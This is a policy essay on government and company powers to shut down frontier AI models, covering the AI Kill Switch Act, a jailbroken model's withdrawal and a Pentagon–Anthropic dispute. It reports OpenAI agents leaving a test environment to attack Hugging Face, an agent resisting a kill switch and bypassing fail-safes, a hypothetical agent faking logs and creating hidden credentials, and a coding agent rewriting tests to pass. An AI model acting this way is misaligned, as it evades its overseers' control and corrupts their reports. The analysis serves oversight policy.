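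Anthropic proposes three safeguards, which lawmakers could combine:

- The agency would have to ask a court for each remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would lapse unless a court upheld it.
- It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and could not rely on its own assessment of the danger.
- It would have to treat equally capable models alike and ignore anything unrelated to their risks or test results, and a developer could seek fast judicial review.

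Of the three safeguards, the limit on the agency's own judgment would probably do most to prevent favouritism, but it is also the riskiest. If an evaluator were lenient, the agency might be unable to act even with good evidence of danger. The agency could reject a lenient evaluator as unqualified, since using an unqualified evaluator is a listed violation, but an official who could do that freely would regain much of the discretion the safeguard removed. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on who chooses the evaluators. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases, which would make it harder for developers or officials to pick one that suits them.

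### What the infrastructure claim adds

The case for binding control rests on the danger a model poses. An official who fears that a model will help attackers shut down a water company has a reason to test the model or delay its release, whether or not the company uses AI. Critical infrastructure matters to this argument because it is a likely target.

Dependence on frontier AI is mostly a reason for earlier access to new models. If hospitals and utilities need the best models to defend themselves, they benefit from getting them early. Executive Order 14409 treats them as users with this need, directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This need is a reason to put them near the front of a staged release, but it does not support requiring a licence.

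However, dependence affects when a government should deal with a hazard. If officials are going to stop a model, they should try to do it before people build essential services around it. Release is also a good time to set the terms on which a developer may later withdraw a model, since customers can still choose another supplier.

### Fable 5 under each control

A notification requirement would have changed little if, as a source close to Anthropic said, the company gave notice anyway. But a formal filing would have settled the later argument about what officials knew and whether they had approved the release.

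Compulsory testing might have helped if it had included more outsiders. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the order, so if someone had found the jailbreak early in a 30-day test, the company could perhaps have fixed it before launch. But officials and Anthropic would still have disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and under a testing rule the company would have made the final decision. If the test had found nothing, officials would have found it harder to explain why they wanted the model offline three days after release.

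A staged release would probably have made the most difference. If Fable had gone first to Amazon and a few hundred other vetted customers for a month, Amazon's researchers could have reported the same jailbreak while few people were using the model, and Anthropic could have limited access to that group until it fixed the problem. Foreign customers would have received access later rather than suddenly losing it. Staging would not have settled the government's worries about China, which concerned an organisation that already had access to Mythos. To address those worries, officials and Anthropic needed to agree on criteria for choosing partners.

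If Fable had needed a licence, it could not have gone on sale until officials approved it. If they had found the jailbreak, they could have refused the licence, even if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic said. If they had missed it, as the real testers did, Fable would have launched, Amazon would still have found the flaw, and officials would have had to decide whether to withdraw a model they had just licensed.

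## What a shutdown order can and cannot stop

An official who decides to withdraw a model has to specify what should stop. Many lawmakers want a "kill switch" to stop an AI system in an emergency, but Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is unclear what the switch would shut off.

### Six ways to stop a model

"Shutting down a model" can mean at least six different acts. The times in the table are rough and assume that whoever must act is willing.

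| Act | Who must act | How fast | Reversible? | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking some users | The developer, or the cloud company that holds their accounts | Minutes for a named account; weeks if the company must first check who its users are | Yes | People who use an application built on the blocked account |
| Withdrawing a capability | The developer | Hours for a crude block; weeks for a precise one | Yes | Users whose harmless requests look similar |
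| Suspending a hosted service | The developer and any cloud company that also offers the model | Hours | Yes | Every customer |
| Halting training or internal use | The developer | Minutes to hours, once staff know which jobs to stop | Yes, from the last saved copy | No customers at first |
| Deleting weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Minutes per copy | No | Everyone who used the deleted copies |
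| Stopping an agent on someone else's computers | The owner of the computers, the supplier of the agent's model, or both | Hours to days after someone finds it | Partly; stolen data stays stolen | Other users of the same machines |

Blocking only some users requires knowing who they are. The June order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in an evening, so Americans lost access too.

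Suspending a hosted service is easier than it sounds because the developer can stop accepting requests without visiting each machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. DW describes a kill switch as a company disabling or throttling several technical processes. Anthropic had both models offline less than five hours after receiving Lutnick's letter.

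IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's technology chief should control the kill switch for a model built into business software. Both probably need one. A hospital that sees its scheduling agent misbehaving should be able to disconnect it at once, which leaves the service running for every other customer.

Halting training or internal use doesn't affect customers at first, though they may wait longer for the next model. Outsiders can't see whether a company has stopped, so a regulator would have to trust the company or have examiners inside it.

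Deleting the weights is the only measure on the list that nobody can undo, and it also destroys evidence investigators might need. Officials can rarely be sure they have found every copy. In most emergencies it would be better to suspend the model and keep one copy under guard.

### OpenAI's search for its own agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when its agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then had to find and stop agents that it hadn't known were outside the test environment.

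The attack took place over the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement. The Record reported that the company knew an AI agent was responsible but did not know whose it was.

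*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out what OpenAI knew and when. On the day of the disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered an attack on its own internal systems and began revoking credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to them. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same one, and told the public on 21 July.

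The victim therefore contained the attack about a week before the company responsible knew it was involved. During that week, officials with the power to order a shutdown would not have known where to send the order. If they had written to every developer, OpenAI might have replied in good faith that it had nothing to stop. An order halting all hacking tests at every AI company might have worked, but it would have stopped many harmless tests along with the dangerous one.

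Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. Anyone shutting down such an agent has to revoke the secrets it has collected as well as stop it running. OpenAI could have noticed the incident sooner. In its technical report, the company says its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, which suggests that it watched its test models less closely than the products it sells.

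Most of the evidence about the delay comes from OpenAI. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period ends before the week when OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. OpenAI (2026) says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped it confirm what the models had done.

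OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports. Automatic shutdown suits internal tests, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. In a service that hospitals use, a false alarm would cause an outage, so automatic shutdown there would need a fallback model.

Two House members responded to the breach with a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The bill might not have covered this breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

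### How reach falls as copies spread

A shutdown order is most effective when one company controls every copy of a model. If an American developer hosts a model in Virginia and Ireland, its staff can shut it down in both places with one instruction, although the Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) gives the global spread of data centres as a reason kill switches are hard to build.

An order to the developer alone may not stop a model when several cloud companies hold its weights. If the developer kept the right to withdraw the model from all of them, it still needs each one to comply. Without that right, officials need a separate order for each cloud company. Some customers also license a model's weights and run them on rented machines, and the developer may have no way to switch those copies off.

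Nobody has a list of all the copies of an open-weight model. Officials could order American cloud companies to stop running the model, and that would affect many users, because the largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own. The order would not stop a company that had downloaded the weights from running the model on its own servers.

A government may have no power to shut down a model run abroad. The US government can forbid American firms to offer a Chinese model, but it can't make the Chinese developer Moonshot switch off a server in China.

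An agent can also move between these categories. *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* quotes Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, on the "harness", a short program that passes instructions to a model and turns the replies into actions. If OpenAI cuts off a harness, the harness can connect to Anthropic instead, then to a cloud company's model, then to a Chinese one. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop the agent. In the same article, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says that stopping a system in one building could be "trivially easy".

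Vermeer and Nguyen can both be right, because Vermeer describes one known site and Nguyen describes an agent that could be anywhere. But Nguyen sets a very high standard. An agent usually needs an account with each hosted supplier, and suppliers can warn each other about a dangerous agent. If they all refuse to serve it, it is left with weaker models, and limiting it to those may be enough to protect most targets.

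A shutdown power has the most effect on suppliers that keep control of their models. Anthropic checks its customers, blocks some requests and can end access within hours, so it can easily comply with an order. A developer that has published its weights can do little to comply. The June order removed Fable 5 but did not reach Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7.

Developers might be tempted to publish their models' weights to escape shutdown orders, but few are likely to do so for that reason alone, because they would give up much of the revenue from selling access.

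A shutdown order is still useful while only hosted models can do the most dangerous work, such as the hardest browser attacks in CAISI and AISI's tests. An order to a handful of American companies would cover almost every model with that ability. But open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks, so a shutdown can give defenders only that long to repair their software. If it lasts much longer, it mostly harms the customers of the company that obeyed.

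### Cutting the power

If nobody can or will stop a model through its software, officials might try to cut the electricity to its computers. The Brown University paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law.

The paper considers a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. It excludes an emergency that threatens civilisation, because officials might then ignore the legal obstacles. In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed frontier model, adapts them for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

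Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise. The earlier steps fail for different reasons:

- The firm's monitoring shows nothing, because the agent supplies false logs.
- Revoking the agent's credentials doesn't work, because it has created others that nobody has listed.
- The developer can't shut the model down, because it has no control over the firm's copy.
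- The data centre's operator could switch off the machines, but it may refuse or be unreachable.
- Network companies could cut the connection, but officials would have to reach many of them, one missed route would leave the agent online, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both.

The remaining option is to cut off the electricity supply. The paper identifies five ways an order to do this could fail, including difficulty finding the agent's computers, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The computers are hard to find partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

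Data centres are built to survive a power cut. Colgan and colleagues report two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2026 the US Energy Department relied on this backup power when it told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave, leaving more grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The generators would eventually run out of fuel, but an agent could do a great deal of harm before then.

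Cutting the grid connection will probably become less effective, because a utility can't disconnect a building it doesn't serve. Owens and Bazilian (2026), in *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks*, expect a meaningful share of new data centre capacity to supply some or all of its own power by the end of the decade.

Congress wrote the emergency electricity powers mainly to keep power flowing and the grid reliable, so they offer little support for cutting power to shut down an AI system. Cutting power to a shared data centre would also disrupt every other tenant once the backup failed.

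For these reasons, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court if the companies involved won't act voluntarily. A judge can order the data centre's operator to act. The operator can switch off one tenant's machines and leave the others running, and it also controls the generators. They warn that getting a court order takes time. In urgent cases, however, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order lasting up to 14 days without first hearing the other side. Officials would still need a legal ground for the order and the building's address.

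American courts have helped to stop harmful software on other people's computers. In April 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut allowed the Justice Department to replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a program that criminals had installed on about two million computers. The new servers sent infected machines in the United States a command to stop running it. This worked because the copies took instructions from servers that officials could seize. An agent that calls a hosted model can be stopped in a similar way, because the model's supplier can cut off its access. The agent in the Brown example runs on its own copy of the weights, so stopping it requires stopping the machines it runs on.

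None of this would work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, as Colgan and colleagues acknowledge. For slower agents, officials could save time by keeping an emergency contact for each large data centre and agreeing in advance with its operator how to isolate one tenant's machines. A judge would then only have to tell the operator to do it.

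## Who may order a shutdown, and on what grounds

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue that lawmakers have left unclear what an AI kill switch would turn off, who would decide to use it, and when its use would be justified. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), tries to settle the last two questions.

### The text of the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. The text Lieu posted (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives the shutdown power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA.

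The bill applies to AI systems created with more than $100 million of computing power, at American cloud prices. A company has duties if it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. These duties apply only if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year.

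That last test counts only revenue from the covered technology, so a retailer with $50 billion in sales would have no duties under the bill if its AI model brought in only $100 million. Summaries differ on this point. A news story on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) describes the bill as covering AI companies that generate at least $500 million a year, which sounds like total revenue.

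The wording also leaves unclear whether "such technology" means one system or all of a company's covered systems together. If it means one system, every new model is exempt until the year after it earns $500 million. Fable 5, launched in June 2026, would have been exempt at launch because it had earned nothing in 2025. The sponsors can hardly have meant to exempt the newest and most capable models. The secretary could probably fix this, since the bill requires CISA to update both definitions by rule every year.

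A developer that only publishes weights would probably have no duties because it offers no hosted service, but a cloud company that earned $500 million from running the same weights would have them.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend individual accounts, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

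The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, all of which must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
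- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm its compliance, which CISA would verify. The secretary would also have to report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

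A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no expiration date for the order.

Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company earning $500 million a year from its models would lose nearly 15 days' revenue for each day it disobeyed. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to keep running. The provision that lets the attorney general seek a court order may therefore be more useful against the largest developers.

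### The bill's prospects after the midterms

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. It has support from both parties, and the legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists cosponsors who joined as late as October. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the current term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill.

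He will be better placed to do so in January, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. According to Lau and colleagues, the incoming Democratic majorities will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump said in September that existing powers over technology companies were adequate, which Reuters took as an indication that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. If every member voted, overriding a veto would require 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 56 Democratic senators all in favor, at least 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

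### The June order and the July breach under the bill

Rep. Ted Lieu's office complains in a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The office claims the bill deals with both that case and the July breach at Hugging Face, but the bill's text doesn't fit either case well.

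In June, officials had a report of a jailbreak but no known attack. Nobody had died or lost $100 million, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything. A jailbroken model that writes attack code is doing what its user asks, which weakens any argument officials could have made that this was a loss of control because the model pursued a goal Anthropic did not intend. Amazon's research also probably counts as testing, which the bill excludes. The secretary would have had to find that an incident had already occurred, so neither fear of what the next jailbreak might allow nor suspicion of Chinese access would have been enough.

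The June case would therefore almost certainly fall outside the bill. But Lutnick could still have sent his letter, because the bill does not change export law.

The July breach is harder to classify. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI attributed it to GPT-5.6 Sol working with a more capable pre-release model. If the bill's tests apply to each system separately, they exclude the pre-release model because OpenAI had not offered it to anyone.

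The exclusion for testing is a bigger problem. OpenAI said the incident happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt "advanced exploitation", so it could argue that everything the agents did was structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they attacked a real company. The government's reading is more sensible, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it.

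OpenAI might also argue that its agents had no unintended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the system was directed to do something "and then did it" (Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026)). OpenAI had asked the agents to carry out exploits, though presumably not against Hugging Face. The breach probably became a covered incident once the agents got out, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI would have had a serious case against any order.

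The bill fits the incident poorly partly because Lieu's text is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face or OpenAI had said anything in public. That date also counts against the concern, reported by Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. Congress could fix the exclusion by limiting it to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment, but an order would still have come too late to stop the attack.

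### Who else might hold the switch

Other proposals put the decision in different hands.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Appeal afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Appeal after a quick hearing |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's judgment | None needed |
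| Anthropic's proposed bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Judge rules first |
| California panel's plan | State officials | A dangerous system whose developer refuses to act | For legislators to settle |

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate on 16 September to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A developer knows its own system best and can act within minutes. But if it thinks the danger is minor, as Anthropic did in June, Kennedy's bill would not let officials who disagree overrule it.

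The California plan deals with that problem by letting officials step in only when a company refuses. A panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom published the plan in November, and it would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Waiting for a refusal gives the company some warning, since someone has to ask it first. Legislators would need to define refusal carefully, because officials and Anthropic still disagree about whether the company refused in June.

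Under the bill Anthropic has been promoting, the Commerce Department would be the only agency able to block a release, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*). Requiring a judge's approval is the best protection against a politically motivated order, and it need not be slow if the department has its evidence ready, because judges can hear emergency requests within hours. It would work badly if officials had only a worrying report and no time to investigate.

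### Objections to a statutory switch

An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that mandatory shutdown controls would add new weaknesses to digital infrastructure, and compares them with the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration promoted that chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials decrypt them with government-held keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access, and the plan later collapsed.

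The comparison is weak because the AI Kill Switch Act does not give the government its own access to the shutdown controls. It requires companies to be able to turn off their own services, which Anthropic could already do in June. The controls would still attract attackers, since anyone who stole the right credentials could cut off every customer at once. An attacker might also do this by forging a government order. Companies could reduce both risks by requiring two people to approve a shutdown and by confirming any order through a contact agreed in advance.

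The model might also prevent its own shutdown. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines an AI that changes its servers' passwords and locks its controllers out. Tom's Hardware reports a milder, real incident in which one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes before people stopped it by hand. That is a good reason to keep shutdown controls on machines the model can't reach, and to test them regularly.

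The CyberScoop article argues instead for compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability. These measures would make incidents less likely, but they wouldn't stop one that had already begun.

A shutdown can also hurt people who rely on the model, as IT Brew points out. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. Under Lieu's bill most would not, because their software would fall below the thresholds, but they could still lose it if it ran on a covered model that was shut down. The bill gives them little protection, because CISA must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the secretary need not weigh that risk when issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but a proportionate response to a serious incident can still do more harm, by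 disrupting hospitals, than the incident itself. Congress could require the secretary to compare the two harms and to use a backup or an earlier version of the model where that would be safe enough.

A president might use the power against a company he dislikes. Some observers suspected this in June, and a federal judge had found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation. Under Lieu's bill, the secretary must consult two officials, but all three work for the president. Supporters can point to the report to Congress and the appeal to the D.C. Circuit as safeguards, but neither would necessarily come quickly. The bill also exempts what companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders would struggle to check the evidence.

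Since the president can already use export law, a statute with a stricter trigger could make abuse harder, but only if it replaced the older powers. The FRONTIER Act tries to replace them for catastrophic risk, while Lieu's bill adds a new power without removing any existing ones.

The bill's trigger is also vague. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. In ordinary use, this could count as a loss-of-control scenario even if nobody is harmed. Large developers probably see this every day, so they might have to report thousands of trivial incidents, and a secretary looking for a pretext to order a shutdown could nearly always find one. The duty of proportionality should prevent a full shutdown over a rewritten test, but only after a court has enforced it.

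So the trigger covers harmless misbehaviour but misses a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has used. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) compare AI switches with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when they detect hazardous conditions. Refinery operators can measure pressure and set a limit before anything goes wrong, but AI has no comparable measure, so a statute has to describe the harm instead. The simplest improvement would be to require serious actual or imminent harm for all four kinds of incident.

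Thierer also worries that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety. That is possible, but a duty to keep an off switch working covers only a small part of AI safety, so companies would still have plenty to compete on.

### Notice and time to repair

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants officials to try much milder measures before ordering a shutdown. Maldonado proposes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that a developer receive written notice, a chance to respond and correct the problem, fixed timelines and a way to appeal. She notes that the government presented its evidence verbally in June.

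Maldonado bases her proposal on how researchers handle flaws in ordinary software. Someone who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and allows time for a repair before making the flaw public. Likewise, officials would describe a jailbreak to the developer in confidence and set a deadline for fixing the safeguards. If the repair failed, they could require extra safeguards around the dangerous capability or limit the model to vetted users. They would try these steps before a worldwide shutdown unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe. She points out that Mythos 5 became available again to about 100 vetted American institutions, which shows that the government had a narrower option.

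Choosing how long to allow is difficult. The 18 days that Anthropic took to announce its new classifier would be reasonable for a minor jailbreak but much too long for a serious one. Maldonado therefore wants a standard scale for rating jailbreaks, like those the security industry uses for software flaws. The two sides would then at least be using the same standard, though they might still disagree about the score.

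She would also require officials to show, before they restrict a hosted American model, that open-weight or foreign models don't already offer the same capability. This test might have decided the June case, since Anthropic claimed that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstration. It is a good rule for a single narrow capability, but officials should still be able to act when the American model is far more reliable than its rivals or can combine several steps that they manage only separately. Attackers gain from either advantage even if each step is available elsewhere.

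### What a shutdown power has to specify

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Lieu's bill leaves gaps even on the decision itself. The table compares the bill's terms with a tighter version that borrows from the other proposals.

| Part | AI Kill Switch Act | A tighter version |
|---|---|---|
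| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Listed serious harm has occurred or is imminent |
| Standard of proof | The secretary "determines" it | Reasonable grounds at first; more likely than not for an extension |
| Decision-maker | Homeland security secretary | A named official, then a judge |
| Scope | Proportionate to the incident | The narrowest measure that would work, weighed against harm to users |
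| Notice | Users hear after the order, where practicable | Written reasons for the developer at once; warning for essential services where safe |
| Duration | No limit | Seven days unless a judge extends it |
| Review | Reconsideration within five days, then the D.C. Circuit | A judge's ruling within the seven days, then appeal |
| Compensation | None | Payment if the order had no reasonable basis |
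| Restart | No conditions | A test named in the order, and a deadline for officials to run it |

The main difficulty is reconciling speed with due process. A hearing before the order gives the developer a chance to show that officials are wrong, but it also gives attackers days to exploit the flaw. American courts have long allowed officials to act first in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize and destroy supposedly rotten food without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. That remedy would help an AI developer less if the case took a year and the model was out of date by then.

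Surveillance law is a better model. The attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The judges can see classified evidence, which a shutdown case might well involve. A shutdown statute could work the same way, with the order lapsing after seven days unless a judge extended it.

The standard of proof for a shutdown order should generally rise with the order's length, because a longer order costs users more. An order is justified if the harm it might prevent, multiplied by the chance of preventing it, exceeds the daily cost multiplied by the number of days. Suppose that a day offline costs users $20 million and the feared attack would cost $1 billion. A seven-day order would cost $140 million, so it would need more than a 14 per cent chance of preventing the attack. A 30-day order would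 cost $600 million and need a chance above 60 per cent. These figures are invented, and real costs would not rise so evenly, since some users would find a replacement within days while others might run out of workarounds.

Under the tighter version, a judge would have had to rule on the June order by the 19th. Experts could have run the reported jailbreak on other models within that week. If the judge had sided with Anthropic, Fable 5 could have returned up to 12 days earlier. If the judge had sided with the government, the model would have stayed off until the new classifier passed the test named in the order, and that test would have been public. Maldonado notes that in the real case, neither side published the standard that satisfied the government.

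Under Lieu's bill, Anthropic would have had to ask for reconsideration by 14 June, and the secretary would have had until about 19 June to answer. If the secretary had not answered, the company would have had only an appeal with no deadline. In the Campbell coal plant case, a ruling took more than a year.

Quick review doesn't fully remove the conflict. Customers bear the first week's losses before anyone independent has looked at the evidence, and a judge who hears a frightening classified briefing may extend almost any order. Officials could also let one order lapse and issue another on slightly different grounds, so the statute should require new evidence for a second order against the same model.

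Compensation for mistaken shutdowns would make officials more careful, but if they had to pay for every mistake, they might hesitate in a real emergency. Limiting payment to orders that had no reasonable basis would avoid most of that problem, but a hospital harmed by a shutdown would get nothing if officials acted reasonably and turned out to be wrong.

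## Duties to keep a model available

Limits on shutdown orders constrain only governments, but a hospital would also lose a model if its supplier ended the contract. If people depend on frontier AI, the law has to settle when a supplier may stop providing it. The answer depends on who is withdrawing the model and who would lose access to it.

The state can withdraw a model from the public, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 in June. A company can withhold a model, or some uses of it, from the state, as the Pentagon accused Anthropic of doing. A company can also cut off a customer, as OpenAI planned to do to the coding tool Cursor. A utility's duty to serve restrains only companies, so it would not have helped anyone who lost Fable 5.

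### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, looser terms than it gave commercial customers. These terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision.

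These limits caused no trouble for a long time. While they were in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

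Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and stop the government from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

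Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The federal personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, an agency would do this before it has to disconnect anything. The speed suggests that few of these agencies relied on Claude for essential work, or that they hadn't checked whether they did.

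The government alone caused the interruption. Anthropic did not switch anything off, and it had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth based the label on two statutes. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers similar risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

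Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. It won a preliminary ruling in California on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

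In the final California ruling, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company due process and misused section 3252. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

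The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under FASCSA on 25 September, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The department feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It pointed out that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation.

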